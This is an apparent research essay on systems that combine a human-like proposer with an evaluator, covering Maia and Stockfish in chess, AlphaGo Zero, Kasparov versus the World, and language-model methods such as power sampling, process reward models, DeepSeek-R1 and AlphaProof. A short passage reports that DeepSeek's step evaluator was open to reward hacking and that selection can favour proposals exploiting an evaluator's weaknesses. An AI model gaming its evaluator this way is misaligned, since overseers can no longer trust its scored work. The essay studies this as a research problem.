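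A second experiment, in Go, avoids most of these problems. Search results made almost no difference to predictions for amateurs, even highly ranked ones. For professionals, they reduced prediction error by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The earlier professionals could not have been copying a program, because no program available to them played at their level. The gains are small, and the Go models learned from far fewer decisions than the chess models did. Still, the results support the view that the best players differ from good ones partly in how well they choose among moves that both would consider.

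That is encouraging for the selection argument up to the level of the best humans. Someone could test it beyond that level by restricting Stockfish to a human model's top k moves, for several values of k, and playing it against unrestricted Stockfish and against strong players. No such match appears to have been published. Carlson notes that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, can blend a model of human moves into its search to play in a human style. But blending is another soft method, so it would not show how strong an engine can be when strictly confined to predicted human moves.

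### AlphaGo Zero and the ceiling

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero by self-play alone, starting from random moves. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

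The paper warns that human data may "impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn from it. The 100–0 score can't establish this on its own, because the two programs differed in much more than their use of human games. AlphaGo Zero had a newer type of network, called a residual network, and used one network for both the prior and the values. When Silver and colleagues tested these changes on the same training data, each added about 600 points. If both gains carried over in full, they would account for about 1,200 of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the larger AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the rollouts and trained its value estimates on different games.

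AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same type of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. However, its training began with human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and hand-designed inputs. Master lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The human games may explain some of that difference, but the rollouts and inputs could also have contributed.

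Master had earlier beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human play does not prevent superhuman strength. But this is little evidence about how strong a program can be if it must keep to human moves, because Master learned from its own searches after its initial training, and its prior could move away from human play.

In another comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves and the winners of human games. It predicted 60.4% of moves on the server's games, better than any earlier network. AlphaGo Zero defeated the player built on this network within 24 hours of starting training. The two players had the same architecture, but they differed in both proposer and evaluator. On professional games, the human-trained network's predictions of the winner had a mean squared error of 0.207, compared with 0.177 for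 AlphaGo Zero. The human-trained player may therefore have lost because of its evaluator, even if its proposals were good enough.

The best isolated test of the proposer is still from 2016, when AlphaGo played better with a human-trained prior than with a stronger self-play network. The way AlphaGo Zero learns may explain why its result appears to conflict with this one. The earlier self-play network learned to win games without search, which pushed it towards a single move. AlphaGo Zero's prior learns to match the share of simulations that the search gives to each move, so it can keep several good candidates. During training, the program also adds random noise to the prior at the start of each search so that it may try any move. Such self-play could combine the variety of human proposals with better judgement about which moves are worth searching.

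AlphaGo Zero also gains from training its prior on the results of its own searches. Without any search, the larger version's network has a rating of 3,055, only slightly below the 3,144 of the distributed program that beat Fan Hui. The original human-trained network scored 1,517 without search. Some of the gap between the two networks comes from the newer architecture, but at every move, a program that keeps a fixed model of human play must repeat search work that AlphaGo Zero has learned to avoid.

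These comparisons are strong evidence that human games are unnecessary for superhuman Go, and that learning from search beats imitating people. They do not show how strong a program could be if it used AlphaGo Zero's evaluator to choose only among human-like moves. Such a program might be much weaker than AlphaGo Zero and still beat every human player.

How much weaker AlphaGo Zero would be if it searched only over predicted human moves depends on how often it needs moves that people would not consider. During training, it rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. Yet the larger version, which had never seen a human game, correctly predicted professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the network trained on human games. Researchers could measure the remaining difference by running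 a model of human play on AlphaGo Zero's games and counting how many of its moves fall outside the model's top five or top 16.

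## How much of the strength comes from the evaluator

A program that let Stockfish choose among the top 16 moves from a model of human play would probably beat every human player. But Stockfish can already do that alone, so one could object that all the strength comes from the engine, and that the human-like proposals only stop it from playing some of its best moves.

In chess, this objection is largely correct. Maia-3's proposals are much better than random ones. Its top 16 moves include a strong player's move 99.8% of the time, while 16 moves picked at random from 35 would include it only 46% of the time. But an engine can list all 35 legal moves without Maia-3, and that list always includes the best move.

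The objection is weaker when the evaluator cannot list the options. No lawyer could read every possible letter to a landlord, and a proof checker can only confirm proofs it is given. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the evaluator would achieve without a proposer. Stockfish would play superhuman chess and the lawyer would write a good letter, but the proof checker would produce nothing. If a proposer and a proof checker together prove a hard theorem, the ideas must have come from the proposals.

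### Building strength from a modest evaluator

Even in chess, a system can be stronger than its evaluator, because search can add strength. A program that could recognise only checkmate found the rook sacrifice by searching, and Allie, whose value function came from human games, reached about grandmaster strength.

Even with search, a system with a weak evaluator can play far worse than a strong engine. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) added tree search to a Maia model that imitates players rated around 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the site where they play. The search used only Maia's own move predictions and evaluations. Against Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, Maia scored 0.5% with search and 0% without it.

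Experiments with people as evaluators were more successful. In 3-Hirn ("three brains"), two different chess programs each propose a move and a person chooses between them. In *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, Althöfer reports that many experiments between 1985 and 1997 showed a gain of about 200 rating points, for programs of widely varying strength. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* reports that amateurs using commercial programs in this way reached world-class level. In a later version, each program listed several moves. Althöfer (1998) made the choices himself and beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in a random order.

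An amateur's judgement can improve a team that plays far better than the amateur does. The amateur only has to choose between moves that a strong program proposes, which is much easier than finding good moves. But these results don't show that a modest evaluator can get superhuman play out of human-like moves, because the proposals came from chess programs.

### The Maia–Leela team

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested how much the evaluator's strength matters. They took the idea from "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, where players could use computers. Teams of people and programs consistently won, although the programs were already stronger than any person.

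In their experiment, the proposers were a Maia model rated 1900 and a Leela network of about the same strength. Neither used search. If both recommended the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two moves. The opponent was an old version of Stockfish searching to depth 1. Each team played 1,000 games, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. The table gives the average score, counting a draw as half a win, and the approximate Elo gain calculated from it.

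| Player or manager | Score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 | −35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| Team managed by newer Stockfish, depth 1 | 0.48 | 55 |
| Team managed by newer Stockfish, best result at greater depths | 0.50 | 70 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 | 100 |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 0.80 | 310 |
| Newer Stockfish playing alone, depth 15 | 0.94 | 555 |

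Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so the gains came from the managers' choices and not simply from mixing two styles.

The results partly support the objection. Restricting the engine to two proposals lowered its rating by almost 500 Elo points, so the restriction was severe. But if all of the team's strength had come from the engine, a stronger engine should have made the team much stronger, and raising the manager's search depth from 1 to as much as 15 added only about 15 points.

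Shoresh and Loewenstein say the explanation is probably the "curse of knowledge", experts' difficulty in imagining what less expert people will do. The engine scored each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose Leela recommends a move that wins only if the team then plays four precise replies. A deep search finds the win, so the engine chooses the move. On the next turn, neither Maia nor Leela recommends the required reply, and the team is left in a bad position.

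The trained manager learned from the team's own results. At each disagreement in its training games, Shoresh and Loewenstein had the team play out both moves to the end of the game, with the current manager making the later choices. They used the results to train the next manager, then repeated the process. This is policy iteration, and through it the manager learns how well this particular team does from a position.

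The trained manager's input was only the board, not the moves Maia and Leela recommended. It paid more attention to pieces under attack than to others, so it had learned something about chess. But it paid no more attention to the squares involved in the recommended moves than to those in random legal moves. It seems to have learned when to choose each player's move without evaluating the moves themselves.

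The experiment doesn't prove the curse of knowledge. The trained manager had practised against the same opponent it faced in the test, which may explain some of its advantage over the engine. A cleaner test would give the engine a model of Maia and Leela and let it evaluate the positions the team would actually reach.

The oracle's score also depends on knowing exactly how the opponent will reply, which is impossible in a normal game. At each disagreement, the oracle simulated both moves to the end of the game, using the better team member for its own later moves and an exact copy of the opponent for the replies. If all the programs always play the same move in the same position, the oracle can win by repeating any win it finds in simulation. Each later disagreement gives it another chance to find one, because the weaker player's move opens a line it has not yet simulated. Shoresh and Loewenstein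 treat 0.80 as a lower bound on what the best possible manager could achieve with these two players, but that manager would also need to know the opponent's replies in advance.

Three more experiments paired the same Maia with stronger Leela networks. With the first network, both the trained manager and the engine acting as manager improved on Leela alone, and this time the engine did better. With the two strongest networks, neither manager helped, but the oracle still produced large gains while choosing Maia's moves sparingly. Maia, the weaker player, apparently offered a few very valuable moves, but they were hard to identify.

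### Whose continuation a value function should assume

A value function should estimate the outcome if the system itself continues, with the same proposer suggesting the steps and the same evaluator choosing among them. The rook sacrifice, for example, was the best move for a system that sampled five candidates per move but not for one that sampled three, because with three it too often missed a follow-up.

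Values therefore go out of date whenever someone changes the proposer, the evaluator or the number of candidates. A human overseer can make the same mistake as the engine. A housing lawyer might approve an opening sentence that sets up a subtle legal argument because the lawyer could finish it, even though the model writing the letter may not be able to.

Hamade and colleagues found independent evidence for this in two forms of team chess. In the first, a coin toss before each move decides whether a strong or a weak player makes it. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move. The weak player was always the 1100-rated Maia, and the opposing team paired an identical Maia with Leela.

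The search built on Maia, which had scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, won 60% of the points as the brain. Plain Maia scored only 40% in the same role, so weakness alone doesn't explain the result. In the coin-toss game, the best program considered who might play the next two moves and chose the move with the highest average winning chance. It scored 66.5%, compared with only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but its weak partner lost an average of 3.4 percentage points of winning chance per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.2.

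Some of this gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. In hand and brain, the search did not improve its own partner's moves, and its advantage seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes. The evaluator therefore has to predict everyone who will act next, including opponents. Predictions that match only the players' strength may not be enough. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the Maia partner with a weakened Stockfish of about the same rating, a program trained to play with Maia lost its advantage.

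### Judging a step and finding one

If the evaluator is a person, the scheme can exceed that person's ability only where good steps are easier to recognise than to find, as with forced checkmates. Suppose each player always has 30 legal moves. To find a mate in three by trying everything, a program might have to examine 30^5, or about 24 million, sequences of moves. To check a plan that has an answer to every defence, it needs to follow only the opponent's choices, or 30^2 = 900 sequences.

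Even this advantage has limits. Verifying a plan for mate in ten would require checking about 20 trillion sequences. Hamade and colleagues note that some good moves may have no short explanation, because computer scientists believe that evaluating game trees in general lies outside NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs a computer can check quickly.

Proofs and computer programs are easier to check in stages. A proof checker can confirm a lemma before anyone uses it, and a programmer can test one function before writing the next. These checks show that a step is valid, but someone still has to judge whether it helps. A correct lemma may be useless for the theorem, and a function that passes its tests may belong to a badly designed program.

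When setting a business strategy or the direction of a research project, judging an option is often as hard as coming up with it. The results may take years and depend on many later decisions, and nobody can go back and try the alternative. An experienced scientist may be able to rule out some hopeless proposals, but choosing the best of ten reasonable ones requires much the same understanding as thinking of it.

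In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano sets a lower standard for the overseer, who needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more" to judge its actions well enough to guide it. If an AI must choose which of two boxes contains a diamond, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely given the AI's evidence, not know where the diamond is. This makes it easier to judge a research direction, since the overseer only has to decide what looks best now. But the overseer must still understand all of the AI's evidence, and Christiano calls it an open question whether people could do so in about a week with the help of other AI systems.

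Groups can also find it difficult to judge answers. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite research in which groups failed at analytical problems that one of their members had solved. The other members could not easily verify the right answer, so they voted it down.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. He moved every second day, and the World team, playing Black, chose each reply by vote. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. Four teenage coaches recommended moves, and participants discussed them on an online forum. People both proposed the moves and chose among them, although both sides also used chess programs.

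The World's tenth move shows that accepting a good idea can be much easier than having it. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, found a queen move new to chess theory while looking at positions on a pocket set. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she checked the idea with her trainers, posted it on the forum and told another coach, and the move narrowly won the vote. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

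From then until move 50, the World played every move Krush recommended. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, attributes much of the team's strength to her public analysis tree, which recorded possible moves with the best arguments for and against them. Stronger players began sending her their ideas. This was a tree search carried out by people, which let the team reject lines before playing them. Nielsen argues that the World became stronger than any of its members, and perhaps stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best.

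A reader of Nielsen's essay objects that Kasparov's real opponents were Krush and a few grandmasters, and that the crowd merely followed them. He adds that having a day or more per move removes much of Kasparov's usual advantage in preparation and calculation. Both points seem fair. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90–95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, and that 10 to 20 people did most of the respected unofficial analysis. But Kasparov had his own advisers and could read the World's discussions.

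A vote works well as an evaluator when people's mistakes are scattered. Nielsen reports that on one move 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves, and that obviously bad moves sometimes received up to 10%. These votes did no harm because sensible voters agreed on something better. A vote can go wrong when many people make the same mistake or the best advice doesn't reach them.

The World lost. On move 51, a weaker move narrowly won the vote amid claims of ballot-stuffing. On move 52, two coaches backed an inferior move over Krush's choice, and voters chose it. Later analysis suggested that the World could still have drawn on move 54, but it advanced a pawn instead and gave Kasparov a forced checkmate in 83 moves. Kasparov did not find the winning route in his first analysis after the game.

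On move 58, a delayed email kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. The position was already lost, though many of them blamed the email for the defeat. *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* describes how a later computer analysis of the line Krush had wanted found two wins for White that all the human analysts had missed.

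Later games of this kind had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat nearly 70,000 players in 2024, according to LatestLY. In 2025, more than 143,000 players drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, but they nearly lost a piece on the fifth move. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35% voted for the blunder, which fell only 700 votes short of being played. The game averaged about 16,000 votes per move.

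These games are good evidence that people who propose and select moves together can play far better than most of them could alone, but weak evidence that such a group can surpass the best individual, since the World won none of the three.

### How an evaluator's errors add up

A single bad vote on move 54 lost the World a game it had defended well for months. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and the system cannot go back. If the evaluator chooses wrongly 5% of the time, the system succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, and if it chooses wrongly 10% of the time, that probability falls to 0.9^20, or 12%.

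Longer tasks require a much lower error rate. For an even chance of success, the evaluator can be wrong about 3.4% of the time over 20 steps, but only 1.1% of the time over 62, the number of moves in Kasparov's game. Chess usually allows more errors than this, because a player can often recover from a small mistake.

The ability to go back changes these figures considerably. Suppose that after a wrong step, the evaluator sometimes notices the problem in the new position. The system then removes the step and makes a fresh choice. If the evaluator is wrong with probability e and notices its mistakes with probability d, the system eventually gets each step right with probability

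(1 − e) / (1 − ed).

This assumes that the evaluator never raises a false alarm and that each new choice is independent of the last. Over 20 steps, the chances of success are:

| Mistakes the evaluator notices | 5% error per choice | 10% error per choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| Half | 59% | 34% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 80% |

With a 5% error rate and nine in ten mistakes noticed, the system makes only about one extra choice in the whole task.

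If mistakes can be detected only in the finished solution, the system can start again from the beginning. With a perfect final check, such as a proof checker, a 20-step task takes about three attempts on average at a 5% error rate per step and about eight at 10%. A 100-step task takes about 170 attempts at 5% and 38,000 at 10%.

VGB, the algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues that goes back at random, works without identifying which step was wrong. At each point, it weights every possible next step by the proposer's probability times the evaluator's value for the result, and weights going back by the value of the current position. It then chooses at random according to these weights. A high value for the current position therefore makes the algorithm more likely to go back. But if the evaluator rates a position at twice its true value, the weights for entering it and for going back from it both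 double, so the two effects cancel out over time. This is why VGB's guarantee tolerates evaluator errors along the way.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB, a search method that can backtrack, on a task where many steps were almost impossible for the evaluator to judge until later positions showed whether they had been right. VGB found acceptable answers faster than a method that never backtracked, and its advantage grew with the length of the task. In most of their other tests, VGB's benefits required extra computation.

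Backtracking helps least when the evaluator keeps making the same mistake. If it scores a bad step too highly because it misjudges the position, the search may choose that step again every time it returns there. Selection can also favour proposals that exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, which makes repeated errors more likely. The World's analysts could backtrack through Krush's tree as often as they liked, but that would not have helped them find a win that none of them could see.

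## Language models that select among tokens and reasoning steps

In writing, unlike chess, no evaluator can list every option, so more depends on the proposer. Each time a language model extends a text, it chooses among many thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Writing is also harder to evaluate, because few texts end in a result as clear as checkmate. The results from chess and Go therefore apply to language models only if the models propose good human-like steps and something can score those steps accurately.

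### How human-like the proposer is

A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, is the nearest equivalent to Maia, but not all of its training text is written by humans. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, reports that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Post-training, the further training that turns base models into assistants, makes them somewhat less human-like. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. In almost every comparison, the base model gave the participants' actual responses more probability than its post-trained version did. The differences were small, and models trained to reason fell behind their base models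 by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. But the gap is growing. For instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 human decisions in games. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base models beat the post-trained ones at predicting people by nearly ten to one. The post-trained models predicted better in one-round textbook games, where people are more likely to play as theory recommends. A post-trained proposer seems to suggest what a sensible person ought to do, which is not always what people do.

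Neither study tests whether models write proofs or plans as people would. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could change a model's reasoning more than these experiments suggest. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, without worked solutions written by people, because these often leave out reflection and checking. R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, which few people would do in a written solution.

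This training changes surprisingly little at the level of single tokens, though. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one using SimpleRL and the other using DAPO, a less conservative method. In text that the trained versions wrote, their next-token predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO. Where the predictions clearly differed, the token that the trained model ranked first was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and 80% for DAPO.

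The few changes greatly affect accuracy. The team had the base model attempt problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount, the team used the trained model's next token instead. With SimpleRL as the trained model, changing about 38 tokens per solution, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, about the same as SimpleRL's own score. With DAPO, about 280 changes raised it to 44%. When the team did the reverse, replacing about 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's lowered SimpleRL's accuracy to 8%.

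This is close to step-level selection. The trained model acts as an evaluator at a few forks, and the base model writes the rest. But the trained model could also insert tokens that the base model would almost never write, and the team says these rare cases may be important. A direct test of coverage would restrict the trained model to the base model's top three tokens.

### The size of a step in text

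The same experiment suggests that people would be bad at scoring single tokens. The tokens that derailed SimpleRL's solutions mostly looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

Larger steps give the evaluator more to judge, but none is free of problems:

| Step | What an evaluator can judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Very little without predicting the rest | Good and bad choices look alike |
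| Sentence | Whether it is true and clear | A true sentence may lead nowhere |
| Reasoning step | Whether it follows from earlier steps | It is often unclear where a step ends |
| Agent's action | What the action did, such as fixing a failed test | Some actions are irreversible |
| Step in a formal proof | Whether it is valid, with certainty | A valid step may not help |

DeepSeek found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning. In mathematics, a model can learn to mark the end of each step. Other systems cut the text into blocks of a fixed length. This is simple, but a block may stop mid-sentence, and its score then depends on a guess about the rest.

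Actions are easier to score when the agent can try them safely. An agent that edits a copy of a program can run the tests and undo the edit if they fail, so it can search a tree of possible edits.

### Likely tokens and likely texts

Some selection needs no separate evaluator. Most language models have a temperature setting, and lowering it shifts probability toward the tokens that were already more likely. At a temperature of 1/α, where α is greater than 1, the system raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α and rescales the results to add up to 1.

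Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this does not favour likely texts in the same way. They recommend power sampling, which raises the probabilities of whole texts to the power α.

An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, each *a* or *b*. It starts with *a* 45% of the time and always follows it with *b*. The other 55% of the time, it starts with *b* and then writes either token with equal probability. The most likely text is *ab*, at 45%, while *ba* and *bb* have 27.5% each.

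With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.45 and 0.55, and rescales them. The system now starts with *a* only 40% of the time, so *ab*, the most likely text, becomes less likely. Power sampling instead squares the probabilities of the three texts, which raises *ab* to 57%.

In general, the two methods give a next token t these weights, before rescaling:

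- Low temperature: p(t)^α
- Power sampling: p(t)^α × Σ p(r|t)^α

The sum covers every completion r. It equals 1 if the model has only one way to continue and is smaller if the probability is spread over many. In the example, it is 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. The sum works rather like a value function, because it makes the choice of a token depend on what may follow.

Calculating the sum exactly is impractical for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate power sampling by repeated rewriting. The system writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours more likely texts. After ten attempts, it adds another block. This search can go back to any earlier point, and it is guided only by the proposer's own probabilities.

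Karan and Du tested the method on a small Qwen model for mathematics, with one final answer per problem. They compared it with a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
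| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from low temperature alone. Power sampling added about six points but generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A vote among nine ordinary answers would use about as many tokens and might also have improved the score. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes an approximation that takes less compute.

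These results show that a model can do much better without any outside judgement of its work. But a method that favours probable texts is unlikely to find anything like Move 37. It probably helps by removing mistakes, as low-temperature sampling did for the chess model that outplayed the people it had learned from.

### Scoring steps of reasoning

Choosing an unlikely step because it is good requires an evaluator. For reasoning in ordinary language, this is usually a process reward model, which learns to score the intermediate steps of a solution. Early work, including *Let's Verify Step by Step* and a 2024 paper by Snell and colleagues on guided search, made these models look promising.

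*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with less encouraging results than earlier work. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters proposed steps, and a process reward model from the same family evaluated them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions, by final score | 72.7% |
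| Beam search, better of two versions | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 complete solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |

The simpler step-level methods were significantly worse than choosing among eight complete solutions. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not, but they generated considerably more text, so choosing among complete solutions would probably have had a larger lead over them at equal compute.

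The evaluator seems to have been the weak point. At least one of the eight complete solutions was right 79.8% of the time, but the evaluator often failed to choose a correct one. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only at about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Step-level selection depends on those early scores, whereas choosing among finished solutions doesn't have to. The evaluator was also less reliable on kinds of problems it had not been trained on.

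Step-level selection also had little room to improve the results, because this proposer could solve most of the problems within eight attempts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how step-level selection would perform on harder problems, though it is good evidence about this evaluator.

A system can also combine the two methods. The algorithm in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) develops several solutions in parallel. For each solution, it samples a few possible next blocks, keeps the best one, and repeats until all the solutions are finished. It then chooses among them by score or by a weighted vote. With eight solutions and four candidate blocks for each, every round generates about as much text as extending 32 independent solutions, so the method can be compared fairly with best-of-32. Developing several solutions in parallel also limits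 the damage from one bad early choice.

The evaluator in this algorithm learns to predict how often the original model would succeed if it finished the solution alone. As with the rook sacrifice, it may therefore undervalue steps that the full system could exploit.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek tried both process rewards and Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, and found neither worth using in large-scale training. For process rewards, it was hard to define a step and to determine whether one was correct. Automatic labels were not always good enough, and people could not label enough steps. The evaluator was also open to reward hacking. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but decided that their benefits in training were too small for the computation they required.

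DeepSeek modeled its tree search on AlphaGo's. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a value model guided a search over them. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the company limited how many the search could explore from each point, which could leave the search stuck with poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train. AlphaGo's search had improved as its value estimates improved, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that progress with text.

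This account gives no measurements of the failed attempts, and DeepSeek says the failures do not prove that the methods cannot work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used Monte Carlo tree search successfully to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its search picks promising unfinished branches from anywhere in the tree, whereas the usual method restarts from the root each time.

DeepSeek succeeded with R1 by rewarding correct final answers and letting the model write at length. R1 learned to check its work, go back and try other approaches within a single text, so one model proposes, evaluates and searches. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and averaged about 8,800 tokens per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with about 700. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 did but hardly improved GPT-4o's score.

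The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of searching within a text. R1 still benefited from selection among complete answers, with a majority vote raising its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

R1's success doesn't clearly support or undermine the selection argument. The model can explore many lines of reasoning, but no external process selects among human-like steps, and the training that taught it to search also changed the steps it proposes.

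### Formal proofs

Evaluation is much more reliable in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean consists of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean rejects invalid tactics and confirms when a proof is complete.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs one tactic at a time. Its network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in human-written proofs. At that stage it proposed human-like tactics, much as AlphaGo's first network proposed human-like moves. It also learned to estimate how many steps remained in a proof. When a proof splits into parts that must all be proved, the estimate counts only the longest part, which encourages the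 system to divide problems evenly.

AlphaProof's search uses a version of the PUCT formula. It cannot list every tactic, so it samples a few at each position, and samples more if the search keeps returning there. More computing power therefore lets it reach tactics to which the proposer assigns lower probability, as with the soft priors in chess. AlphaProof keeps building one tree until it finds a proof or reaches its limit, without having to commit to a move as a chess program does.

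Wrong value estimates can make AlphaProof waste time or miss a proof, but they can't make it accept a false one, because Lean rejects invalid steps. Lean doesn't reject steps that are valid but useless, so the search still depends on the network's estimates to avoid them.

After learning from human proofs, AlphaProof trained on about 80 million problem statements that a language model had translated into Lean. It tried to prove or disprove them and learned mainly from its own successes. For the hardest problems, it can also generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and train on those. The table shows how often it solved past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The table gives computation as the time a single Google AI chip (TPU) would need.

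| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long solved 10 to 12 more problems per hundred. Training on variants helped further but took far more computation, so the table does not show which method works better with the same amount of computation.

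At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. Only five contestants solved one of these three. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two systems' combined score was at the level of a silver medallist.

AlphaProof's results are strong evidence that tree search can work with steps written by a language model. But AlphaProof was no longer choosing among human-like steps, because reinforcement learning had moved its proposals away from the human proofs. After that training, the final version solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, more than earlier versions solved even with far more search. As with AlphaGo Zero, the proposals and the value estimates improved together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Researchers could find out by freezing the proposer after it had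 learned from human proofs and training only the value estimates.

Later provers use several approaches. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) distinguishes systems that search step by step from those that write whole proofs. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, combines Monte Carlo tree search with reasoning in ordinary language and performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Other provers rely on general-purpose agents. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes one such prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with added tools for Lean.

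Some of these systems now work on research problems. Aristotle and another prover, AxiomProver, have each written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle's design includes tree search, but that alone does not show how much it contributed to Aristotle's results.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning may only make a model better at choosing among solutions it could already write. In that case, the trained model still resembles a system that proposes human-like steps and selects among them. The resemblance is weaker if training teaches the model new ways of reasoning.

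Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

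In another experiment by Yue and colleagues, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes correct solutions easier to sample but does not create new reasoning abilities.

Researchers found that a small model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning, while one of the same size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%.

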